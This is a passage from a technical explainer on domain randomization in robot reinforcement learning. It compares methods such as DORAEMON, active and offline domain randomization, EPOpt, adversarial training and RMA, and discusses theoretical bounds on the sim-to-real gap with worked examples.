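where ξₖ is the list of parameter values in episode k, and σₖ is 1 if the episode succeeded and 0 if it did not. If a new distribution would make a certain friction value twice as likely, successes at that friction count double. The program then adopts the distribution with the highest entropy among those that meet the required success rate. If the policy's success rate has already dropped below α, the program first moves back toward variants in which the policy succeeds more often.

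Tiboni and colleagues used an α of 0.5 in all their experiments except those comparing different values. On a simulated hopping robot, an α of 0.9 kept the range narrow and produced policies that coped with fewer variants. A low α also leaves room for some impossible variants, which they illustrate with a cart that has to hold its position on a slope. If its motor can push with at most half the cart's weight, the cart can't hold itself on any slope steeper than 30 degrees. Policies trained with different values of α all learned to balance on every feasible slope, although lower values meant more training on impossible ones. In two of their six simulated benchmark tasks, performance declined late in training, probably because of training on impossible variants, and they kept the best policy from earlier in the run.

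They also tested the methods on a real seven-jointed arm that pushed a box with an unknown center of mass. Training varied 17 parameters, including the box's mass and the friction in the arm's joints. LSDR, one of the methods they compared, adjusts its training distribution to do well over a reference range that the designer supplies. The simulated figures cover the full permitted range.

| Method | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Mean final distance from target on the robot |
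|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 15.1% | 4 of 30 | 8.1 cm |
| Fixed wide range | 0.02% | 0 of 30 | 23.3 cm |
| LSDR | 37.8% | 14 of 30 | 7.4 cm |
| Automatic domain randomization | 30.5% | 8 of 30 | 4.2 cm |
| DORAEMON | 66.6% | 18 of 30 | 2.7 cm |

None of the ten policies trained on the fixed wide range learned any meaningful behavior, as Akkaya and colleagues had predicted for difficult tasks. Training with no randomization gave better results. DORAEMON had only four more successes than LSDR in 30 real trials, so their ranking is uncertain, though DORAEMON also clearly led in simulation.

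Tiboni and colleagues think automatic domain randomization did poorly because each test result can move at most one boundary, which made its range grow too slowly. They tuned its settings for their tasks but had far less computing power than the Rubik's cube project. Their result therefore shows that automatic domain randomization uses training data less efficiently, but not that it would fail with much more training.

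### Choosing variants within a given range

Active domain randomization keeps the designer's range for each parameter and changes how often training draws each variant. (Both this method and automatic domain randomization are abbreviated as ADR.) Mehta and colleagues developed it after an experiment with Lunar Lander in which they trained some agents on engine strengths from 8 to 20 and others only on the harder strengths from 8 to 11. The second group did better over the whole range. Every agent could land at strengths above 12, so further practice there was largely wasted.

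With one parameter, a designer can find the difficult variants by trying them. With eight, as in one robot task, this is no longer practical, so a second learning agent looks for them. It proposes variants, and the policy runs in each one and in a reference variant with default settings. A separate network, the *discriminator*, learns to tell which of the two a recorded movement came from. If the discriminator can tell easily, the policy is behaving differently in the proposed variant, which suggests that the policy has trouble there, and the proposing agent receives a higher reward. As the policy improves in that variant, the difference and the reward shrink, and the agent moves on to other variants.

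In Lunar Lander, the proposals were spread roughly evenly across engine strengths for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines, and shifted to weak ones after about 800,000 steps. The final policy was almost as good as one trained on the hand-picked difficult range.

Mehta and colleagues tested policies on small, real robot arms that had to reach a point or push a puck, changing the motors' torque or the puck's friction by hand. For each method and setting, they ran five policies on 25 targets each (125 trials). Policies trained with active domain randomization performed as well as or better than those trained on uniformly sampled variants, and their results varied less.

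However, a policy can behave unusually in a variant because the variant is impossible. With engine strengths from 6 to 20, the search concentrated on engines too weak to land with, and this ruined those policies. Mehta and colleagues see some benefit in this because a designer who looks at the proposals can spot a badly chosen range before testing a robot. But the method does not correct the range, whereas DORAEMON would move back once its success rate fell too far. The same problem arises when researchers choose which generated game levels an agent should practice on.

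### Fitting the range to recorded data

If the real system has already been in use, its records can help to set the range. *Offline domain randomization* fits a distribution of simulator parameters to such a record before training begins, so the robot doesn't have to run an untested policy. The record consists of transitions, each with a state s, an action a and the state s′ that followed. The method looks for the distribution p that makes the recorded transitions most likely:

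maximize over p: Σ log E_ξ∼p [ P_ξ(s′ | s, a) ],

where P_ξ(s′ | s, a) is the probability of the recorded next state in a simulator with parameters ξ, and the sum runs over all the transitions. Suppose a puck slid 12 centimeters after a push. If the simulator makes that distance likely with a friction of 0.3 and very unlikely with 0.1, a distribution centered near 0.3 gets a higher score. Training then draws its variants from the best-scoring distribution.

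In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025, published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026), Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell proved when this works. As the record grows, the center of the fitted distribution converges to the true parameters and its spread shrinks to zero. This convergence is in probability, which means that a large error becomes less and less likely. If the likelihood also changes smoothly enough with the fitted distribution, the fit converges with probability one.

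The proofs also assume that the real system corresponds exactly to some setting of the simulator, that the designer knows limits within which the true parameters lie, and that the simulator's predictions change continuously with its parameters. They require every recorded transition to have some minimum probability under every distribution the method might consider, although Fickinger and colleagues show that the basic result holds under a weaker condition.

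The record must also contain informative behavior. If the arm never touched the puck, the puck's friction cannot be estimated, however much data there is. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the method then converges to the set of distributions that explain the recorded behavior equally well. Some of these may be badly wrong about what happens when the arm does touch the puck.

The assumption about the simulator is the least realistic, since simulators leave out real effects. Without it, the method converges to the best fit the simulator allows. In that case, Fickinger and colleagues bound the sim-to-real gap by the policy's shortfall in the fitted simulator plus a penalty of 4H²Δ, where H is the number of steps in an episode (not the entropy) and Δ is the largest difference between the fitted and real probabilities of what happens next. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode has 100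 steps, no policy can have a gap above 100, while the penalty is 40,000 × Δ. The bound is therefore informative only if Δ is below 0.0025, which requires an extremely accurate simulator. The robot may still do well with a less accurate one, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Narrowing the range also has some theoretical support. Fickinger and colleagues cite an earlier upper limit on the sim-to-real gap that grows roughly with the cube of the number of candidate simulators, if each simulator is equally likely to be drawn and the simulators are clearly distinguishable. The actual gap may grow much more slowly. The paper does not give a corresponding rate for offline domain randomization, and its convergence theorems do not specify how many transitions a designer needs.

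A range fitted to recorded data covers uncertainty about the robot as it was at the time of recording. With enough data, that uncertainty disappears and training narrows to nearly a single variant. This can be a disadvantage if the robot's conditions will change, because worn motors or a heavier puck may put the new conditions outside the range. Automatic domain randomization tends to do the opposite, widening the range as performance improves.

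### What the designer still chooses

In all of these methods, a person decides in advance which parameters can vary. Akkaya and colleagues listed what their simulator could vary, and even the random forces that stood in for unnamed effects were on that list. Tiboni and colleagues chose the 17 parameters for the box task, and in all their experiments they set outer limits for each parameter and defined success. Mehta and colleagues set the boundaries within which their search could propose variants. Offline domain randomization can estimate only the parameters that the simulator has.

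Automatic domain randomization leaves the fewest choices to the designer, since it can keep widening the parameter ranges as long as the policy performs well. But it varies only the parameters the designer listed. If the list includes the puck's mass and friction and no one thought of a magnet under the table, training will never include a variant with a magnet, however high the entropy of the training distribution rises.

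## The compromise a policy without memory has to strike

A single policy has to serve the whole trained range, however the designer sets it. If the policy can observe which variant it is in, it can act differently in each. A memoryless policy that can't observe the variant responds to the same observation the same way in every variant, so training has to find the response that works best across the whole range.

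### Averaging over the floors

In the floor example, a memoryless policy has to choose one speed for both floors. A fast step earns 10 on firm ground and -20 on ice, while a slow step earns 4 on either. If the two floors are equally likely, a fast step averages -5 and a slow step 4, so the robot learns to move slowly. That is the best choice on ice, but on the firm floor it gives up 6 per step, or 120 over a 20-step crossing.

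If ice has probability p, a fast step averages

10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p,

which is more than 4 whenever p is below 0.2. With ice on one crossing in ten, fast steps average 7, so the robot learns to move fast. When it does meet ice, it loses 20 on every step and finishes the crossing with -400, where a slow robot would have finished with 80. Choosing at random between fast and slow steps doesn't help, because the average then lies between those of the two pure policies.

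The result also depends on how well the designer's choice of p matches reality. If ice makes up half of the training episodes but only one in 20 of the crossings in the real building, the robot will earn 4 per step, while a fast robot would have averaged 8.5.

When actions can take any value, the compromise may be an action that isn't right in any variant. Suppose a box needs a push of 10 newtons on one surface and 20 on another, and the penalty grows with the square of the error. If the surfaces are equally likely, the best single push is 15 newtons.

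A policy without memory doesn't have to compromise if the same action is best in every variant. *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (Slaoui, Clements and colleagues, 2019) separates variation in appearance from variation in physics for this reason. The color of a wall shouldn't change how a robot moves, so in principle one policy can be the best for every color. Friction usually changes the best movement, so a policy that can't detect how much friction there is has to use movements that aren't the best for some levels of friction.

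### Training on the worst variants

A policy can have a high average score and still do very poorly in rare variants. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) introduced a training method that concentrates on those variants. The policy has no memory and never receives the simulator's parameters.

1. The program draws 240 variants from the trained range and runs one episode in each.
2. It ranks the episodes by return and keeps only the lowest-scoring fraction, ε.
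3. The learning algorithm updates the policy using only the episodes it kept.

With ε = 1 the program keeps everything, which is ordinary domain randomization. With ε = 0.1 it keeps the worst 24 episodes. The method approximately maximizes

E[ R(π, c) | R(π, c) ≤ Q_ε ],

where R(π, c) is again the expected return of policy π in variant c, and Q_ε is the return that the policy fails to exceed in a fraction ε of variants. This is the average return over the worst variants, which statisticians call the conditional value at risk. As ε shrinks, it approaches the return in the single worst variant, which is what worst-case training in the strict sense maximizes.

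In the floor example, suppose a fraction p of crossings are icy, and p is less than ε. The worst fraction ε of a fast robot's crossings then includes all the icy ones, which make up p/ε of it. Over these crossings a fast step averages 10 − 30p/ε, which is more than the slow step's 4 only if p is below 0.2ε. With ε = 0.1, the robot therefore moves fast only if fewer than one crossing in 50 is icy. With average-case training, it moved fast if fewer than one in five was icy.

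Training only on the worst fraction ε of episodes protects against hard variants that are too rare to affect the average much, but it lowers the return in ordinary ones. On a simulated hopping robot, setting ε to 0.1 instead of 1 lowered the average return by about 5 percent and roughly doubled the return at the 10th percentile. It also wastes data, since at ε = 0.1 the program learns from only one in ten of the episodes it simulates. Training was unstable if it started with a small ε, so Rajeswaran and colleagues began with ε = 1 and lowered it later. They explain that the program learns by finding good episodes and making them more likely, and the worst episodes include few good examples.

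The ranking also uses one episode per variant, so an easy variant can count as a hard case because of an unlucky start. Impossible variants are a more serious problem. If the range included Lunar Lander engines too weak to land with, the lowest-scoring episodes would mostly be crashes that no policy could have avoided. Average-case training would waste some practice on them, but worst-case training could spend nearly all its updates on them.

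### Training against an adversary

EPOpt can only find hard cases among the parameters that the designer varies. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues argue in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that nobody can list every way a simulator may differ from reality. They propose representing the differences as forces. For example, unexpectedly high friction acts like an extra force at the point of contact, against the direction of motion.

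A second policy, the adversary, learns to apply these forces to chosen points on the robot, such as its feet. At each step, the adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's. Training alternates between the two policies, starting with the robot's, and updates each for some rounds while the other stays fixed. In the simulator, the adversary can also have powers that the robot lacks, such as suddenly changing the friction or a mass, but in the experiments it applied only forces. Against the hopping robot, it learned to push backward while the robot was in the air and to reduce the robot's grip on the ground.

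The designer limits the strength of the adversary's forces, and this limit plays the role of ε. When the limit is zero, training is ordinary reinforcement learning. A stronger adversary makes the robot train on worse cases, but one that is too strong can prevent it from ever completing the task.

Adversarial training did little or no harm to performance under normal conditions. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per method on each task and compared the best ones without any disturbance. On a simulated two-legged runner called Half-Cheetah, the adversarially trained policy scored 5,444 and the ordinarily trained one 5,093. On a walking robot, the scores were 5,854 and 5,418. On the hopping and swimming robots, the adversarially trained policy scored about 1 percent lower. Training for robustness therefore doesn't always reduce normal performance, at least when the ordinary policy is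 not already the best possible.

However, the robot can learn to counter one particular adversary rather than disturbances in general. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) give the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary supplies wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may become unstable when the wind stops. When they tested robots against adversaries from other training runs, the robots' scores collapsed.

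Their remedy is to train several adversaries and draw one at random for each episode. If the robot learns to counter the north wind, another adversary can gain by blowing from the south, and the robot eventually has to walk in a way that withstands both. They compared this with domain randomization on three simulated robots. The adversaries only added small disturbances to the motor commands, while domain randomization varied the robot's mass and friction during training. The table gives the average score over the range of masses and frictions used for domain randomization, with ten training runs per method.

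| Training | Hopper (one leg) | Half-Cheetah (two legs) | Ant (four legs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No variation | 1,182 | 5,659 | 6,336 |
| Randomized mass and friction | 2,662 | 3,864 | 6,743 |
| One adversary | 1,094 | 5,593 | 6,349 |
| Three adversaries | 2,039 | 5,912 | 6,432 |
| Five adversaries | 2,021 | 6,323 | 6,438 |

A single adversary gave almost no benefit, and on the hopper it slightly lowered the score. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that Pinto and colleagues did better because they had carefully chosen where the forces acted. Several adversaries helped, but with more than three, the hopper's scores on further tests tended to fall, possibly because each adversary got less training.

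Randomization was best on the hopper and the ant but 32 percent worse than no variation on Half-Cheetah. Vinitsky and colleagues found that the randomized policy did well at low friction and poorly elsewhere. They attribute this to the average objective, which lets a policy trade performance in one part of the range for performance in another. But a policy that maximized the average would score at least 5,659, because a policy trained without variation reached that score on the same range, so training must also have failed to find the best compromise. Vinitsky and colleagues also suspect that the optimization was partly to blame, and when they moved the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, randomization produced the most robust policy.

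Adversarial training has its own optimization problems. It looks for an equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither side can gain by changing alone. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) notes that this can be prohibitively hard to find with neural networks. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) reports that earlier work found instability even in simple problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. An adversary that can change the physics may also choose unrealistically hard variants. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) addresses this problem, which most earlier methods avoided by assuming that the designer had set suitable limits.

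### What wide ranges cost in recent measurements

An intermediate randomization range often works best. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three ranges for training a humanoid robot to walk at a commanded speed. The typical error in forward speed was 0.35 meters per second with the narrow range, 0.20 with the middle one and 0.27 with the wide one. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed.

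*Robust Neural Policy Distillation of Long-Horizon FCS-MPC for Flying-Capacitor Three-Level Boost Converters* (2026) found a similar pattern in a power converter, a device that changes the voltage of a current. The study trained neural networks to imitate a slower controller, each on 10, 30, 50, 80 or 100 percent of the full range of variation. The best balance came at 30 to 50 percent. At 80 percent and above, the networks could respond worse to sudden changes, although their average efficiency stayed nearly constant. Every network trained for the same 40 passes through its data, so longer training might have improved results at the widest settings.

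On a small quadcopter, *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) found that too little randomization made the height less accurate and too much significantly worsened control overall. It recommends varying mass, inertia and motor properties by 10 to 20 percent either way. The reward settings were the same for every range, and tuning them for each one might have improved the results. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) tested four range widths on several simulated tasks with different learning algorithms. Narrow randomization often worked better than no randomization, but broader ranges could reduce the gain, and the best width depended on both the task and the algorithm.

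These measurements combine the performance lost to the compromise itself, which would remain even after perfect training, with the loss that comes from learning getting harder as the range grows. Slaoui and colleagues measured the second loss almost in isolation by varying only the background color in a game where a cart balances a pole. The color doesn't affect the best action, so the policy doesn't have to compromise. An agent trained on an eighth of all possible colors still learned more slowly than one trained on a white background, and an agent trained on half of all colors ended with a lower score. In a car-racing game with every background color allowed, agents trained with ordinary randomization or a version of EPOpt did not learn to drive.

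How hard it is to learn a policy also depends on the algorithm. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), the widely used algorithm PPO struggled when training pushed the simulated humanoids every one to three seconds. Two newer algorithms, FastSAC and FastTD3, produced policies that could walk under the same pushes, and trained policies for two humanoid models in about 15 minutes.

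Training without randomization does not always improve performance in simulation either. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) trained a car to drive in controlled skids and tested each version in 100 simulated trials. Leaving random disturbances out of training raised the success rate from 75 to 80 percent, a difference that could easily be chance, but only the version with full randomization worked on the real car. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained and tested without randomization was slightly slower in simulation than the randomized one. With that policy, the real bicycle vibrated strongly and fell immediately. Randomization can therefore reduce performance in simulation only slightly or not at all, and the return in simulation is a poor guide to whether randomization helps on the real robot.

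### Reducing the loss

The simplest way to reduce the loss is to narrow the range. For precise movement, Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, recommends calibrating first and then varying only what remains uncertain. Like fitting the range to recorded data, this makes the policy more precise but less prepared for change.

Another approach keeps the range and makes learning easier. Brosseit, Hahner and colleagues (2021), in *Distilled Domain Randomization*, attribute the failures of wide ranges to updates that vary a lot from one to the next because they combine data from many variants. They train a separate expert policy in each of a set of sampled variants, where learning is more stable, and then train a single memoryless policy to imitate all the experts. In their tests, this policy matched or beat the other methods they tried, including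 ordinary randomization, although the results in simulation were mixed.

Imitation doesn't remove the compromise. In the floor example, the firm-floor expert moves fast and the ice expert moves slowly. Brosseit and colleagues use a measure of imitation error that is smallest when the student copies the average of the experts, so the student here would move fast on half of its steps. It would average 7 per step on firm ground and -8 on ice, or -0.5 overall, while a robot that always moves slowly gets 4. Imitation works better when the experts already agree on most actions.

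Slaoui and colleagues use the fact that colors don't change the best action. Their agent trains in one variant only, and they add a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

L = L_RL + λ × E ‖f(s) − f(φ(s))‖².

L_RL is the ordinary learning objective, s is an observation, φ(s) is the same observation with its colors changed, and f is the network's internal representation of its input. The penalty grows when changing the colors alters that representation, and λ sets its weight. The agent trained with this penalty scored consistently well across colors it had not trained in, and its learning curve was similar to that of an agent trained only on white. Applying the same penalty to friction would be harmful because it would teach the network to ignore information it needs.

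Engineers can also reduce how much the policy has to learn. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds model-based assistance to a learned controller for a vehicle's drive system, to make wide randomization ranges easier to learn and the resulting policy less conservative.

### When there is no time to identify the variant

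A policy that behaves acceptably in every variant needs no time to find out which one it is in. In the floor example, with both floors equally likely, a robot with memory could take one fast step as a test. On ice, the test loses 24 compared with a slow step. On firm ground, it gains 6 on that step and on every later one. The expected loss and gain are equal over a crossing of four steps, so on a shorter crossing, moving slowly throughout is better even for a robot that remembers everything.

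Catching a ball is a real task of this kind. In *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, Ren, Wang and colleagues trained a robot arm to catch balls on a flat plate, from which they easily bounce or roll off. In training, the arm began to move about a tenth of a second before the ball arrived, and each episode lasted one second. The robot didn't know how bouncy or slippery the ball was, and it couldn't have learned this by watching the ball approach, because these properties hardly affect a ball until it touches something.

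Ren and colleagues simulated many balls at once on the same plate, rather than drawing one ball per episode. The balls could not touch each other, and all of them responded to the same arm movement. The reward was averaged over all the balls, so each training step favored movements that worked for many kinds of ball. In tests with four types of real ball, released from ramps of three shapes, the policy trained with 200 balls at a time caught 41 of 60, while a policy trained with one ball at a time caught 8 of 60. The single-ball policy also reacted badly to errors in the measured position of the ball, so the balls' physical properties do not explain the whole difference. If the simulated balls move too far apart, a single movement can no longer suit them all, and learning becomes unstable.

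This kind of compromise is possible only if some action is acceptable in every variant. Moving slowly is acceptable on both floors. But if one floor required a step to the left and the other a step to the right, no single action would work on both, however long the policy trained.

Where such an action exists, it also works when conditions change mid-episode. If the firm floor turns to ice at step 11, a robot already moving slowly loses nothing, while one that has sped up loses at least one step before it can react.

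## How a policy with memory identifies the variant it is in

If one step is enough to identify the floor, a robot with memory doesn't have to use the same speed on every floor. Suppose a slow step carries the robot slightly less far on ice than on firm ground. A single sensor reading gives only the robot's present position, so it can't show the difference, but a policy that remembers the previous position and the command can calculate the shortfall.

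Such a policy can take one slow step, then move fast if the floor is firm and stay slow if it is ice. It earns 4 + 19 × 10 = 194 on the firm floor, compared with 80 for moving slowly throughout, and it earns 80 on ice. If the two floors are equally likely, it averages 137, only 3 less than a policy given the floor type in advance.

Even if only a fast step revealed what the floor was like, a robot that tested it this way would average 128 on a crossing of this length.

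### How training teaches a policy to adapt

The robot learns to speed up after a normal first step without anyone programming that rule. Early in training, it picks its speeds roughly at random. Episodes in which it happens to speed up after a normal step bring high returns, and episodes in which it speeds up after a short step bring low ones. The learning algorithm adjusts the network to repeat what led to the high returns. The network can do this only if its running summary records the length of the first step, so training also favors weights that record it.

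A policy needs both memory and varied training to identify the variant it is in. A robot trained only on firm floors would learn to go fast at once, because the length of its first step would never affect which speed was best.

After training, the weights stay fixed, and only the running summary changes while the robot moves. Akkaya and colleagues call this *meta-learning*, or learning to learn, because ordinary training has produced a network that itself learns about its surroundings. Engineers call it online system identification.

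### The theory of a hidden variant

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) worked out how much return such a policy can lose. They model domain randomization as a set of equally likely variants. The program draws one for each episode without telling the policy which. Reinforcement learning theorists call this a latent Markov decision process, where "latent" means hidden.

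They assume that training finds the policy with the highest average return over the set, out of all policies that may use the whole history of the episode. For that policy they bound the sim-to-real gap,

Gap(π) = R*(c*) − R(π, c*),

where c* is the variant that matches the real environment, R(π, c*) is the return that policy π can expect there, and R*(c*) is the return of the best policy for that variant. For the robot that starts with one slow step, the gap is 6 on the firm floor and 0 on ice. For a robot that always moves slowly, it is 120 on the firm floor, and it would double if the crossing were twice as long.

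The best policy for a single known variant needs no memory, so a policy needs memory only because the variant is hidden. Without memory, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of steps, H. Chen, Hu and colleagues prove that memory makes it grow much more slowly in the three cases they treat.

In the easiest case, the set has M variants and every two of them are clearly distinguishable. This means that for every pair there is some action, in some state, whose possible outcomes have noticeably different probabilities in the two variants. Adding up the differences in probability over all the outcomes must give at least δ. If a step slips with probability 0.1 on one floor and 0.6 on the other, for example, the sum is 0.5 for slipping plus 0.5 for not slipping, or 1. The gap is then at most a constant times

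D × M³ × log(MH) × log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴.

S is the number of states. D is the *diameter*, meaning that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. The episode length H appears only inside logarithms, so lengthening an episode from 100 to 10,000 steps raises the limit by a factor of less than 8. Fickinger and colleagues cite a limit of this form to support narrowing the range.

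If some variants may be nearly identical, the gap is at most a constant times

D × √(M³ × H × log(MH)).

The limit now grows roughly with the square root of H, so the average loss per step still shrinks as episodes get longer. No policy can do much better in general. Chen, Hu and colleagues show that for any policy there is some set of M variants, one of them real, for which the gap is at least on the order of √(DMH).

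A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. If two variants differ by a small amount δ, the robot needs about 1/δ² steps to tell them apart, and it loses about δ with each wrong action until then. When δ is 1/√H, the robot needs the whole episode to identify the variant and loses about H × 1/√H = √H. The total loss is smaller when δ is larger, because the robot identifies the variant sooner, and also when δ is smaller, because it loses less with each wrong action.

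In practice the set is usually infinite, because friction can take any value in an interval. The chance of drawing exactly the real friction is then zero, so the theorem instead considers variants close to the real one. It gives a limit, again up to a constant factor, of

D × √(d × H × log(H × N)) / ν(ε) + L × ε.

Here ν(ε) is the probability of drawing a variant within a distance ε of the real one, and L is the most the trained policy's return can change per unit of distance between two such variants. N and d measure how complicated the set of variants is. N is roughly the number of sample variants needed to approximate all the others closely, and d, the *eluder dimension*, is roughly the number of separate observations needed before the remaining observations become predictable.

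A wider range lowers ν(ε) and so raises the limit. If the program draws friction uniformly from an interval, doubling the interval's width halves the probability of the real value's neighborhood and at least doubles the first term. If the return can change abruptly near the real variant, no useful L exists, and the gap can be proportional to H even when the variants have a simple mathematical structure.

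#### Why the trained policy can't be far from a simple one

Chen, Hu and colleagues construct a simple policy by hand and prove that the trained one can't be much worse, without analyzing how the trained policy behaves. When the variants are distinguishable, the simple policy tries the actions that best separate them, discards the variants that fit the outcomes poorly, and then follows the best policy for the one that remains.

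Suppose a simple policy loses at most C in every variant, compared with the best policy for that variant. The trained policy has the highest average return, so its average loss is also at most C. Its loss can't be negative in any variant, so if there are M equally likely variants, it loses at most M × C in any one of them. In the floor example, the rule of starting with one slow step loses at most 6, so the best trained policy loses at most 12 on either floor.

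#### What the theory assumes

The formulas show how the loss grows, but not how large it is for a given robot. With ten variants, D = 10 and δ = 0.5, the factors outside the logarithms in the first formula multiply to 160,000. No gap can exceed H when each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so unless the unstated constant is tiny, the limit would be informative only for extremely long episodes. Chen, Hu and colleagues note that the dependence on M and δ may be looser than necessary. They also assume perfect training, and real training often falls short, as the earlier results for wide ranges showed.

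The diameter assumption rules out irreversible mistakes. Without it, the gap can again be proportional to H, because the action that would identify the variant may also ruin the rest of the episode. A robot hand that drops its object and can't pick it up violates this assumption.

Two further assumptions matter most for a robot whose conditions may change. The first is that the real environment is in the set that training draws from. If it isn't, the bounds don't apply and the policy can fail badly. The second is that the variant stays fixed for the whole episode. A floor that turns to ice halfway across violates this assumption, even if training included both kinds of floor.

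### Disturbing the cube-turning policy

Akkaya and colleagues tested whether their Rubik's cube policy, which they had trained with automatic domain randomization, adapts as the theory suggests. In simulation, they had the hand perform 50 flips, each turning a different face of the cube to the top. They ran 10,000 trials and recorded how long each flip took and how often the policy failed at it.

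The flips became faster during a trial, settling at about 4 seconds each, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first one took. Failures were most common early on. The average times include only trials that reached 50 flips. If they included every trial, the later averages would come mostly from easier variants, because more of the difficult ones would have failed early, and even a policy that never adapted would seem to improve.

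Some of this speedup could come from the hand working the cube into a better position rather than from learning about the variant. The disturbances that Akkaya and colleagues applied after the 10th and 30th flips help separate the two explanations.

**Wiped memory.** Resetting the network's running summary to its initial state, while leaving the cube, the hand and the physics alone, made the next flip take much longer. Later flips sped up again. The delay was smaller than at the start of the trial, and failures stayed close to zero, presumably because the cube was already in a good position. Only the memory had changed, so the policy must have stored something useful there. Because the variant stayed the same, this test doesn't show how the policy handles a change of variant.

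Akkaya and colleagues also drew new values for all the randomized physics parameters while keeping the policy's memory intact. Flips slowed and then recovered, as before, but the policy failed more often than after the memory wipe. They think it was still acting in ways that suited the old physics. The old and new variants were both inside the trained range, but the policy had not practiced switching between them because training set these parameters at the start of an episode.

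In one test, a randomly chosen joint of the hand was disabled partway through the trial. Failures rose sharply and then gradually declined. In a comparison run with a joint disabled from the beginning, the policy kept improving over all 50 flips but never performed as well as it did with an intact hand. When the joint was disabled partway through, the policy never quite caught up even with that comparison run.

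A disabled joint was outside the trained range. The published list of what training varied doesn't include one, although it includes some related effects. Training varied the limits of each joint's movement and the force of the motors. It also mixed the policy's commands with those of a random network,

a = (1 − α) × a_policy + α × a_random,

and could draw a separate α for each joint. At α = 1, the policy would have no control over that joint, though the joint would still move. This may explain why the policy could partly adapt to a fault that nobody had included.

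Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the later fault was harder because the policy's memory may have locked in conclusions from the first ten flips and become harder to update. Alternatively, the policy in the comparison run may have had ten more flips to learn about the fault. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, and a fairer comparison would count flips from the moment the joint failed.

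Akkaya and colleagues also tested the policy on the real hand with fingers tied together, with a rubber glove on the hand, with a blanket over it, and while poking the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy could still perform several flips and rotations under each condition, but they didn't measure how much its performance fell. They noticed that it seemed more likely to drop the cube after being stuck on a rotation for a while. They suspect that the policy had lost information about flipping from its memory after several seconds with a nearly motionless cube.

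### Reading the variant from the network's memory

If the policy identifies its variant, its running summary should contain information about that variant. Akkaya and colleagues checked this with *probes*, small separate networks trained to predict a fact from another network's internal state. Each probe predicted from the running summary whether one parameter, such as the cube's size, was above or below its average. They trained the probes on one set of simulated variants and tested them on another. The policy had never received any of these parameters.

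At the start of an episode, the probes did little better than guessing, but within seconds some were more than 80 percent accurate. For the Rubik's cube, they predicted size better than mass, which they got right only 50 to 60 percent of the time even though it had varied widely in training. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that size has more effect than mass on how hard it is to rotate a face. The policy for the simpler block-turning task stored more about mass, which fits the fact that it turned the block by tossing it.

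Another probe was trained to predict which of eight equal intervals contained the cube's size. Its uncertainty started at 3 bits, equivalent to a guess among eight equally likely intervals. It fell by about 0.9 bits in less than 5 seconds and leveled off at around 2 bits, equivalent to a choice among four. The first flip takes 5 to 6 seconds, so the policy had learned most of what it would store about size by the time the flips became noticeably faster. The policy never identified the size exactly, presumably because it didn't need to.

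For the block task, probes of four policies trained with successively wider ranges predicted size correctly after 4.8 seconds in 68, 75, 79 and 83 percent of cases, from the narrowest range to the widest. The policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer, so the comparison can't show that variety alone improved their memory.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the policy may not use it. A failed probe is also inconclusive, since a small probe might miss information stored in a complicated form. Wiping the memory made the policy slower, which strengthens the case that it uses the stored information.

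### Training a separate estimator

Designers can train part of the system specifically to identify the variant, instead of leaving identification to a single recurrent network. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) did this for a four-legged robot in *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation).

1. In simulation, a network compresses 17 facts about the variant, such as friction and the weight of the load, into eight numbers. The policy receives these numbers along with the state of the robot, and both networks learn together from the reward.
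2. A second network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate the same eight numbers from the last half second of the robot's states and actions. The correct answers are available in simulation, so it can learn by ordinary prediction, without a reward.
3. On the real robot, the module replaces the information that nobody can supply. It updates its estimate 10 times a second, while the policy chooses actions 100 times a second using the latest estimate.

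The module trains on walks in which the policy uses the module's own estimates, which are poor at first. If it trained only on walks in which the policy used the correct numbers, almost all of its training data would show good walking, and it wouldn't learn what to infer from a stumble.

Kumar and colleagues don't need the module to recover friction or weight exactly, because different physical causes can have the same effect on the robot's movement and the estimate only has to lead to the right action. They also tried a policy that took in its recent history directly, without the module, but it walked unnaturally, did poorly in simulation and could run only 10 times a second on the robot's computer. With the module, their system adapts in under a second, while they report that an earlier method needed four to eight minutes of walking data in each new setting.

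Ndir and colleagues argue that the estimator and the policy should be trained together. Many methods first train an estimator to predict everything about what an action will do, then freeze it and train the policy. A policy in a zero-shot test needs only the information that affects its own behavior, so Ndir and colleagues also use errors in the policy's performance to train the estimator. The estimator receives transitions from the same variant during training, but only transitions from the current episode during a test.

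They compared four ways of learning on four simulated tasks, varying one property in each, such as the length of a pendulum or the body mass of a four-legged robot. The table gives the area under the learning curve, averaged over ten training runs. This area adds up the returns over all of training, so higher is better.

| Task | Variant hidden, no estimate | Variant given exactly | Estimator trained first | Estimator and policy trained together |
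|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 287,170 | 283,847 | 285,018 | 285,528 |
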